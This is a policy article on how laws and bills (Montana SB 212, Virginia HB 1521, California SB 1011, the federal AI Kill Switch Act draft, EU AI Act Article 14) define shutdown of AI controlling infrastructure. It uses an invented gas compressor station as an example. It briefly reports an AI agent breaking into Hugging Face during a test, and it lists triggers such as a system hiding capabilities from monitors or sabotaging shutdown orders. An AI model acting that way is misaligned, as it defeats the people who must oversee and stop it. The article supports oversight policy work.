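# What a Legally Required Shutdown for AI in Critical Infrastructure Must Specify

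## What does it mean to shut down an AI that runs infrastructure?

Power grids, gas pipelines, water works and chemical plants run on operational technology, which consists of the sensors, valves, motors and breakers that measure and control the physical process, and the computers that read and command them. Most of those computers follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, on recorded data or by trial and error, so no engineer has specified which command should follow each reading.

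Some laws require, and some bills would have required, that people be able to shut down an AI controller and take back control of the equipment. In a plant, "shut down" can mean at least four things: stopping the model's computation, removing its control over the equipment, halting the physical process, or cutting electricity to the computers. Each can happen without the others, and the consequences range from nothing a customer would notice to a pipeline that delivers no gas. Which one a person needs depends on where the AI is in the plant.

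### The layers of industrial control

Automatic control is built from loops. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe, and a controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint. If the two differ, the controller moves a valve a little, and the next reading shows whether that was enough. The cycle may repeat many times a second. A large plant has hundreds of these loops, and the controllers that keep the process at its setpoints make up the basic control system. The usual hardware is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs the same short program over and over.

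People or systems further from the equipment choose the setpoints. Engineers classify the whole arrangement with the Purdue model, which gives each device a numbered level according to its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies, nine in total from seven countries, places existing and possible uses of AI on those levels.

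| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data that trains models elsewhere |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: SCADA, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
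| 3 | Supervision of a whole site: data archives, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Workflow, threat detection, analysis of plant data together with office data |

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), at level 2, is the system a control room uses to monitor and command distant equipment. It receives readings and sends new setpoints or orders to open a breaker. The control loops run locally, so if the control room loses its SCADA link for a while, the pumps will usually keep running at the last setpoints they received.

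A safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this chain of command. It has its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as shutoff valves, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or at a tolerable level. It does this through a trip, an automatic action triggered when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. While the basic control system continuously keeps the pressure near its target, the SIS may go years without tripping because it acts only if the pressure goes past the point where somebody could get hurt.

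CISA and its co-authors classify some safety instrumented systems, along with the conventional programs that run on PLCs, as AI that does not learn. Under that definition, an order to shut down "the AI" in a plant could cover the equipment that keeps the plant safe.

### Where AI sits today

Control authority is what matters for a shutdown. It is the power to change what equipment does, either by moving valves and breakers or by setting the targets that other controllers follow. Most of the AI that grid companies describe in public does not have this authority.

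ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, is typical. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes the machine learning already in service, which forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. It mentions software that would recommend emergency actions to operators only as a possibility. ERCOT says adoption is slow, partly because it is hard to explain what a model has done. The tools that EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, showed in a March webinar are also assistants. One lets an operator ask about alarms in plain English and has recently begun to suggest basic actions. Another has a group of AI agents work on planning studies once an engineer has approved the scope.

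The California grid operator, CAISO, is further along. It has AI agents in production for reviewing outage requests, the applications that owners file before taking a power plant or line out of service. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the agents process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive of the company that sells the software, so the speed is the seller's figure. The agents have no control authority, so switching them off would not open any breakers, but it would leave reviewers with unscreened requests in the morning, which take analysts around 40 hours to review for each day of outages.

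Software that acts without waiting for a person is rarer. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Its main counterexample is the utility Entergy Louisiana, whose system reads smart-meter data, predicts which transformers are close to failing, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. The survey credits this result to automatic rerouting of power, but it also mentions sending out crews and replacing transformers early, which is work that people do. It is therefore unclear how much switching the AI performs by itself.

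The same survey has a less conspicuous example that is more relevant to shutdown. In fire-prone regions such as California, utilities run models that look for dangerous conditions near power lines, and a high-risk reading can trigger the system to de-energise a line. Even if it is sold as a detector, such a model has control authority once an engineer has connected its output to a breaker. An inspector therefore has to trace an AI's connections to find out what it can do to a plant.

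More recent evidence agrees with the 2025 surveys. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit keep them from bolder uses. One expert told Wilden that most utilities cannot retrace what an AI system took in and did. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise finds little real-time autonomous control. All of this concerns electricity and describes what companies choose to disclose, so it is weak evidence about chemical plants or pipelines.

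CISA and its co-authors advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when an AI influences control directly, a problem can grow before the operators know of it, and the AI may also be too slow for the process.

An AI can also have a role between giving advice and moving valves, in which it sets targets and an ordinary controller carries them out. A few learned controllers have worked this way in real plants. The four kinds of shutdown are easiest to tell apart in this arrangement.

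### A compressor station

Gas loses pressure to friction as it travels through a pipeline, so pipeline companies build compressor stations along the route to keep it moving. The station described here is invented.

A learned controller runs on a server in the station building. Once a minute it reads the pressures, flows and temperatures and sends a conventional controller (a PLC) two targets, a speed for the compressor and an opening for the recycle valve. When too little gas flows through the compressor, it can surge backwards and damage the machine, so the valve returns gas from the outlet to the inlet. The PLC adjusts the compressor's drive and the valve many times a second to meet the targets. It accepts any speed within limits that an engineer has set.

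The station also has an SIS, with its own pressure sensors and shutoff valves. If the outlet pressure passes a fixed limit, the SIS trips the station by stopping the compressor and closing the valves that connect the station to the pipeline. A dispatcher several hundred kilometres away is responsible for keeping gas moving along the whole line. The dispatcher monitors the station over SCADA and can send it their own targets.

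In the Purdue model, the learned controller belongs at level 2 and the PLC at level 1. The learned controller sets targets for the PLC and never operates a valve directly. A bad target still moves the valve, but one step later and within the PLC's limits.

### Four ways to shut it down

Suppose a technician at the station stops the program on the server. The compressor keeps running as before, because the PLC still holds the last speed and valve opening it received. This may be harmless for ten minutes. Then a power station downstream starts up and draws gas, so the targets no longer match demand, and nobody is choosing new ones. A careful engineer would have programmed the PLC to switch to default targets after, say, three minutes without a signal from the server, but somebody has to ask for that feature, because stopping the program does not provide it.

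It can also be hard to tell where the model is running. Server software often restarts a failed program automatically, which is normally useful but can undo a shutdown. If the developer hosts the model in a distant data centre, the technician at the station can't turn off the machine it runs on. CISA and its co-authors suggest that buyers ask vendors whether a product can run on the premises, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

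Taking away control authority is a different operation, and it can leave the program running. The dispatcher turns a selector, on a screen or as a physical switch, and from then on the PLC accepts targets from a fallback controller instead of the learned one. The fallback controller is whatever simpler controller or human procedure takes over. At the station, it might be the dispatcher using a table of speeds. Gas keeps flowing, and the learned controller continues to read the sensors and compute targets. These are now logged so that engineers can compare them with what the station needed and perhaps find the fault.

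Most of the agencies' advice on failsafes concerns this second act. They want a way back to traditional automation or manual operation for every process that AI supports, procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, and purchase terms that give the operator control over disabling AI features. This act can fail if the AI has a second route that the selector doesn't close. A contractor may have left the learned controller directly connected to the recycle valve after commissioning, or a technician may keep reading the targets off the log and typing them in by hand out of habit.

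A trip stops the compressor and closes the valves but does not change the software. The SIS triggers it when the measured pressure crosses the limit, whatever targets the PLC is holding. It neither has nor needs information about whether the learned controller is healthy, faulty or under attack. The trip deals with the hazard of excess pressure in seconds, but the station then moves no gas. The learned controller is still computing and still has its authority, so when the staff restart the compressor an hour later, its next pair of targets takes effect as before. If a bad target caused the trip, the same model can cause another.

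Cutting the power has the least predictable effect of the four, though it looks the most final, because the result depends on what else shares the supply. If the server has its own circuit, opening the breaker has the same effect as stopping the program, but more abruptly and with the loss of any unsaved records. If the circuit also feeds the PLC, the control loops stop too, and the valves spring open, spring shut or stay where they are, depending on what their designers chose for loss of power. The station may then stop in an order that nobody planned, while the dispatcher's screen goes blank. A backup battery may also keep the server running long after someone has opened the main breaker. If the model runs in the developer's data centre, a blackout at the station would leave it running but with nothing to control.

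A plant can lose the computers its operators rely on without losing control of its physical process. CISA's February 2020 alert *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations* describes such a case at a gas compression facility, though it involved no AI. Criminals got into the facility's network and encrypted its Windows computers. The operators lost their control screens, the archive of plant data and the servers that collect readings. The PLCs, which did not run Windows, kept working. The company kept control of the process throughout, and the intruders never gained the ability to control it.

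The staff decided afterwards to shut the facility down. Their emergency plan called for an immediate shutdown, but they judged the incident less severe than those the plan was written for and shut the facility down in a controlled way over four hours. A central control office elsewhere could still monitor the facility but had no equipment to operate it. Because the stations physically depend on each other, other compression facilities along the line also had to halt, though the attack had not touched them, and the whole pipeline was out of operation for about two days.

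The process kept running after the computers failed, until people chose to stop it. The alert is also a reason not to treat a halt as the cautious default, because the halt spread to the entire line even though the direct damage was confined to one site.

The order of the acts also matters. In the invented station, if the dispatcher moves authority to the fallback controller before having the program stopped, there is no gap in which nothing is setting targets. If the steps are reversed, the compressor runs on old targets until the selector is turned. If the dispatcher just phones the station and says "shut down the AI", a technician could stop the program, check that the server is idle and go home. The technician would have followed the instruction, but the compressor would still be running at a speed the AI chose.

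## What have lawmakers required so far?

As of early December 2026, none of the laws and bills described here obliges a plant's owner to be able to take control back from an AI. A statute has to specify which kind of shutdown it requires, because the engineers who must build to it usually can't ask what it means. Few legislatures have tried to write such wording. Montana's came close in 2025, but a committee removed the duty before the full Senate voted. Later bills in New Hampshire and Virginia borrowed from the softened version, and neither has become law. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has been in a House committee since July 2026. The European Union has adopted a rule that calls for a stop button, but it does not apply until December 2027.

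### Montana's first draft

The shutdown duty began in a bill that mainly limits what government may do, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212. If a state or local rule restricts the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, sensors and algorithms, the rule must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lawyers call this strict scrutiny. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as the highest standard courts apply, with the burden of proof on the government. The sponsor, the Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, had passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners two years earlier.

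One section of the January 2025 draft, by contrast, imposed duties on companies. It applied when an AI system controlled a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part", and it bound the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI) but not the developer.

The deployer had to be able to cut the AI off from the equipment and "revert to human control" in a "reasonable amount of time". At the invented compressor station, the dispatcher would do this by turning the selector. Requiring this is sensible, but the time limit is less helpful because "reasonable" could fit very different cases. A compressor can go into surge within seconds, while targets that slowly go out of date may do no harm for ten minutes. An inspector would have to work out a specific limit before failing the station.

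"Human control" is also ambiguous. If the selector switches the PLC to a table of default speeds, no person is choosing the compressor's speed from minute to minute. Almost no large plant could literally be run by hand, and CISA's guidance accepts a return to traditional automation as well as manual operation. A court would probably have read Montana's phrase to allow both, but the draft did not define it.

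When "enacting a full shutdown", the deployer also had to consider, as appropriate, the disruption to critical infrastructure that might follow. It is unclear whether a full shutdown meant shutting down the AI or the whole plant. A deployer could have met the duty to consider disruption by thinking about it and then going ahead with the shutdown anyway.

The last duty, which would have been the most useful to an engineer, required deployers to "implement, annually review, and test" a risk management policy. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a redundancy plan so that the deployer could continue operations and keep control of the facility without the AI. A plant that can only stop does not meet that standard. A technician can check this by disconnecting the learned controller at a quiet time and watching whether the station holds its pressures. But "annually" clearly applies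 to the review and perhaps not to the test. And because the deployer has to test a policy, a company might argue that discussing it around a table was enough.

The draft did not list any events that would require anyone to use the switch, or name the person who should decide. It also provided for no penalty or inspector.

### What Montana enacted

Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed all of this. The Senate's energy and technology committee approved the amended bill by 13 votes to 0 on 25 February 2025. According to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a bill-tracking record, the Senate then passed it 50 to 0 and the House 61 to 38. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April.

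Section 2-10-205 of the state's code, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), now requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The deployer must consider a recognised framework in developing the policy, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. A plan that the deployer has prepared under federal requirements is enough by itself.

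The section sets no deadline for the policy, so a learned controller could run a water works for months before anyone writes one. By then the engineers will have decided whether there is a selector, what the PLC does when targets stop arriving, and whether the AI has a second route to the valves. Those decisions are easy to change during design, but changing them later means rewiring a plant in service.

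The section does not require the deployer to follow, review or test the policy, or to show it to anyone, and the final text of the Montana act has no penalties. Because deployers file nothing, the act gives the state no way to find out how many have written a policy.

The section also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard". The drafters apparently meant ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The error first appeared in the Montana Legislature's amendment and remained in every later version, including the code. It probably does no legal harm, because any other recognised framework also counts, but it suggests that the section had little technical review.

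The amendment also made a less visible change to the act's list of compelling government interests, the purposes that can justify a restriction on computing. In the first draft, one of these interests was ensuring that people could shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control. The enacted version replaced it with ensuring that such a facility "develops a risk management policy". The amendment therefore removed both the shutdown requirement and an explicit ground for imposing one. If a Montana county now wanted to require an off switch at its water works, it would have to pass the strict test without a listed interest that fits. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the county would have a decent argument from public safety.

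People still wrongly report that Montana mandates shutdown. *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law*, in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review among the act's safeguards, but both come from the discarded draft. The mistake is easy to make because LegiScan and the Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* still list the bill under its old title, which ends "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". The Montana Legislature's second printed version also shows the deleted words next to their replacements, so a copy that loses the strike-through marks reads as if both were law. MultiState correctly reported within about a week of the signing that the mandate was gone.

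### The model act and two state bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes model bills for state legislators to adapt. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, says that ALEC adopted its *Right to Compute Act* on 11 August 2025 and that the act closely tracks the structure of Montana's law. The act does follow Montana's law on the right to compute, but it omits the section on infrastructure and puts no duty on deployers. It mentions a risk management policy only in its definition of a compelling government interest, as an example of something a government may pursue. A state that passed the model word for word could still require a plant to have such a policy, but the act itself would not require one.

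HB 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), follows the model closely, adds a right to privacy, and likewise places no duty on anyone who runs a plant. A House committee recommended it 15 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in March 2026. After a Senate vote on 14 May, the bill went to interim study, in which a committee examines the subject between sessions. It did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

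Virginia's HB 1521, which the Republican delegate Wren Williams introduced in January, would require more than Montana's act does. The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026) would make a deployer "develop, maintain, and abide by" a written policy that identifies the foreseeable risks the AI poses to safe and reliable operation and provides for reducing them. The deployer would have to review the policy at least once a year, and sooner after a material change in the system. The bill correctly cites ISO/IEC 42001. It does not mention shutdown, fallback or testing, but a deployer that promised in its policy to keep a working disconnect would have to do so, because the bill would require it to abide by that policy.

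The bill pairs this duty with a safe harbour, which protects a deployer from damages under state law when its AI fails, provided the deployer had a proper policy and substantially followed it. The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or claims for injury or death. If a learned controller at a Virginia compressor station made a bad decision and a factory downstream lost a day's production, the factory probably could not recover the loss, but an injured worker could still sue.

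Each July from 2027, an officer of the company would also have to sign an attestation that the policy exists and that the company complies with it. The state would keep a public register of these attestations. A deployer that failed to file, or filed something materially false, would risk a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. One that failed to file would also lose the safe harbour. The filings would give the state a list of the plants where AI has control, but they would not show whether anyone there could disconnect it.

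A Virginia House committee voted by voice on 2 February 2026 to continue HB1521 to the next session, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1521* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) already lists the bill as dead.

### Is a policy enough?

Supporters of Montana's wording mostly cite liberty and cost. In *The Journal, Fall 2025*, the James Madison Institute disputes the charge that a right to compute leaves AI unregulated. It points out that the act still allows enforcement against fraud and safety risks, and requires documented risk management tied to national standards where AI touches critical infrastructure. The institute also supports making the government show that a rule is needed. ALEC Action, in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, adds that this burden of proof keeps regulators focused on evidence-based threats and illegal conduct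 rather than the tool itself. Zolnikov was blunter about AI rules in other states, telling Pluribus News, "All it does is make it unfair to business," as quoted by MultiState.

A better argument for the softer wording is based on engineering. Montana's code lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure facility, from power plants to large factories, and no single shutdown requirement fits all of them. A halt can also do damage, as it did to the rest of the pipeline in the 2020 ransomware case. If the law had required disconnection within a "reasonable" time, engineers would have had to guess what that meant when designing the system, and a judge would have decided after an accident.

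NIST's framework recommends mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that performs outside its intended use. A deployer who works through the framework in good faith will consider disconnection anyway, and can fit the answer to its own plant. Under the clause on federal plans, utilities also don't have to write the same document twice.

These are good reasons to let each plant choose its own method, but much weaker reasons to drop the required outcome. A legislature can require that a plant be able to disconnect the AI and keep operating, and leave the means and timing to a written policy. The last duty in Montana's first draft did roughly that. The enacted section requires a deployer only to consider the guidance, so a deployer may read NIST's item on disengaging the AI and decide against it. The word "reasonable" might limit this, since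 a court could find that a policy with no way to disconnect the AI is not reasonable. But somebody would have to bring the case, probably after something had gone wrong, and the act has no enforcement provision to bring it under.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9917, focuses on AI developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Lieu described the bill as a response to an advanced model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

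In a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, to write a binding rule within 90 days of enactment. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

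- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing outputs;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how shutting the system down differs from stopping inference. None of the four actions is what Montana's first draft required. If the learned controller at the compressor station were a large commercial model in the developer's data centre, stopping inference would have the same effect as stopping the program on a local server, and would leave the PLC with old targets. Suspending one account is the most precise of the four because it could cut off a single station without affecting the developer's other customers, though that station would still need something else to set its targets.

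The bill addresses this gap only in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing the rule. The list includes graduated measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company might throttle the system by slowing its inference or cutting its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must also consider the risk that these measures will disrupt critical infrastructure.

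Under the July draft, the Secretary could consider throttling and backups and then leave both out of the rule. Descriptions of the bill tend to present these considerations as requirements. Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), says that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems. A news article on his website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), says the bill would establish a graduated framework. For a plant, throttling may not be gentler than a clean stop, because operators may take longer to notice it. A controller that sends targets every five minutes instead of every minute still appears to be working.

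The draft is more exact about what would trigger government action. The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
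- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by acting against instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure.

All four exclude events during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or provoke it to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, the incident behind the bill, might therefore not count as a covered incident, because it began inside a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Department could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it breaks into another company. It would still be unclear whether the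 bill covers an unreleased model.

An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In this provision, the draft does not repeat the Secretary's duty to consider disruption to infrastructure, and it sets no deadline for the system to stop. The company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. The draft requires no minimum warning. Warning matters a great deal for a plant because a dispatcher who hears of the order in advance can turn the selector before the targets stop.

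A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also seek review in a federal appeals court. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department would have 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the binding rule is due at 90 days, so companies might have to build the capability before they had any official guidance on how to do it.

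At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The EU's stop button

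The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only enacted law among these texts with an explicit shutdown provision. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that its overseers can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

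Of the texts covered here, only the Act mentions a safe state, but it does not define the term, and the system that must reach that state is the AI system. On a literal reading, a stop button would comply if it halted the program cleanly while the compressor kept running. A broader reading would include the equipment the AI controls, and Article 14's purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights supports that reading. The power to override an output comes closer to removing the AI's control authority, but overriding one bad target does not prevent the AI from sending another a minute later.

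Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use of a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one optional way to make a system robust. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, but does not specifically require them to test the stop button.

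The Act leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on human oversight and other subjects. They missed the original 2025 deadline, and that October they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed standards.

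That delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in energy and water supply, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028.

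### What each text specifies

An engineer building a shutdown needs answers to the seven questions in the table's columns. "Reliability" means how often the shutdown may fail when somebody needs it, and none of the texts has a figure for that.

| Text | Safe state | Time limit | Trigger | Who decides | Fallback | Reliability | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212, as introduced | No | "Reasonable amount of time" | No | Not named; the deployer must have the capability | Yes, and operations must continue | No | Yes, of the policy; perhaps yearly |
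| Montana 2-10-205, in force | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ALEC model act and New Hampshire HB 1124 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Virginia HB 1521 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No; yearly review of the policy |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 draft | No | None for stopping; "as soon as practicable" for notice and confirmation | Yes, four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Only for the Secretary to consider | No | None in advance; verification after an order |
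| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, but undefined | No | No | People assigned to oversight | No | No | No |

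## Which systems should the duty cover?

A shutdown law has to define the systems it applies to. A 2026 California bill defined them too broadly, so it included simple devices that protect people by acting before anyone could intervene. Several of the other texts risk defining them too narrowly, which would let an owner run a compressor with a learned controller and have no duty under the law.

### California's SB 1011

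Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026. The bill applied to electric and gas utilities and regulated "automated decision systems", a broader class than AI. The staff analysis for its first hearing, the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), summarises the definition as any computational process, "including one derived from machine learning", that issues a simplified output such as a score or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people.

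Such a system became "high-risk" if it performed any one of many listed functions. Some were obvious, such as changing setpoints, valve positions or compressor controls. The list also included prioritising grid switching, ranking gas leaks, recommending when to send a crew, and updating the maps and equipment registers that engineers use. An error in a map can lead a crew to switch off the wrong line.

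The bill would have required a person to review and approve every output of a high-risk system. If the output amounted to an engineering decision, the reviewer would have had to be a licensed engineer. The bill would also have prohibited high-risk systems that could act independently.

The committee's staff found that these rules would apply to automatic reclosers, automatic gas shut-off valves, wildfire models and SCADA. A recloser is a switch on a power line that cuts the power when it senses a fault, such as a branch touching the wire, and restores it if the fault is temporary. An automatic shut-off valve closes when the pressure in a gas pipe changes suddenly or a seismic sensor detects an earthquake. Neither device needs AI, and both are useful because they act without waiting for a person. Under the approval rule, a fallen wire could have stayed live on dry grass while an operator read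 a request to disconnect it. The staff warned that utilities might no longer be able to comply with their existing wildfire plans and safety standards.

The high-risk list named fault isolation, alarms and interlocks. A utility's lawyer could still have argued that a recloser doesn't replace human discretion, because nobody decides case by case whether to interrupt a fault. That is a decent argument, but a utility that relied on it and lost would have broken the law every time a recloser interrupted a fault, such as when a branch hit a line.

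The bill also required utilities to run each system in a "staging mode" for 18 months, or for a period the regulator chose, with people auditing and approving all changes before the system entered operation. It did not specify whether this requirement covered equipment already in service. If the requirement did, utilities might have lost the use of their reclosers for a year and a half. A trial of that length is easier to defend for a new learned controller, since it would include at least one full winter.

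The approval rule would have worked poorly even for the learned controller at the hypothetical compressor station. That controller sends the PLC a new pair of targets every minute, so someone would have had to approve 1,440 pairs a day. Either the reviewer would stop reading them, or the owner would slow the controller until it was of little use.

Six unions sponsored the bill, including unions of utility workers and engineers. McNerney argued that AI can hallucinate, or make confident mistakes, and that without human oversight it could cause equipment failures and outages for thousands of people. The sponsors also wanted to protect jobs. The bill would have required utilities to give unions 180 days' notice before introducing a system that materially changed workers' duties, and to exhaust other options before certain layoffs. The California Municipal Utilities Association objected that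 the bill was a "de-facto ban", pointing out that it exempted spam filters and firewalls but not the platforms utilities use to manage the grid.

McNerney was concerned about unmonitored algorithms and the association was defending reclosers, so the two sides were partly arguing about different machines. Neither argument is a reason against requiring human supervision for learned controllers while letting reclosers operate without it.

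### The amendments

The energy committee passed the bill by 13 votes to 3 on 13 April, and its staff proposed a much narrower version. The rewritten bill dropped automated decision systems and the staging rule. It required the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, to adopt standards by January 2028 for those utilities' use of AI models.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), a bill-tracking page, the April version required human review of three kinds of model: those that made or implemented operational decisions without a built-in approval step, those whose recommendations took effect automatically, and those whose acts could directly and foreseeably cause physical harm or an outage. Reviewers had to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and the freedom to reject an output without facing negative consequences.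 An amendment of 18 May replaced all of this with a requirement to review any use of AI that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". It defined none of those terms, so the commission would have decided the scope.

The new definition of an AI model covered machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) reports the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that this would still cover power plant control systems and outage management software. The new wording was an improvement, since a recloser that follows a fixed rule doesn't obviously infer anything. But the Chamber's reading is plausible, since CISA and its co-authors count conventional PLC programs as AI that does not learn. San Diego Gas and Electric and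 Southern California Gas had opposed the original bill "unless amended". By mid-May, after the April rewrite, the Senate listed them as opponents without that condition.

On 28 May McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, where it remains without a vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The record includes no reason for the move. By mid-July neither house had passed the bill, and GovBuddy's summary still described the abandoned version, including its staging rule.

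### SB 833 and the state agencies

McNerney's earlier bill, SB 833, had a narrower definition. The text in the AI legislation database AGORA, *California SB 833* (2025), covers AI and automated decision systems used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. It defines an automated decision system as one "derived from" machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. SB 1011 put "including" before a similar phrase, which made the phrase an example rather than a limit and extended the definition to every other kind of computation.

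SB 833 also requires human approval before the system acts, unless the designated staff decide that this would be "substantially disruptive". In that case, they review its actions periodically instead. The exception would let a fast safety device act without waiting for approval, but it would also let a fast learned controller do so, and speed is one reason to worry about such controllers.

The larger limitation is that the bill binds only state agencies. *SB 833* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites the wildfire tools of utilities under the Public Utilities Commission as an example of AI in the energy sector. Those utilities are private companies, so the bill would not cover them or a compressor station that one of them owned. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and it was still pending in the Assembly in May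 2026.

The committee's analysis also suggests that organisations may under-report high-risk systems when they classify their own. California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, which state law defines by their legal or similarly significant effects on matters such as housing and credit. All 198 that replied said they did not. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the broad use of AI across those bodies.

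### Two controllers at one station

To compare the other definitions, suppose the owner of the compressor station is choosing between two controllers. One is a small neural network that the owner's engineers would train on the station's records, using perhaps $10,000 of computing, and run on the server in the station building. The other is a large commercial model that the owner would pay to use as an agent. It runs in the developer's data centre, reads the station's data over a network connection, takes instructions in plain English and sends the PLC the same two targets.

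Montana's first draft would have covered both. The title of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) referred to facilities controlled by "an artificial intelligence system", with no further test. The committee that removed the shutdown duty added a test. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), the system must be based on machine learning and must make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision".

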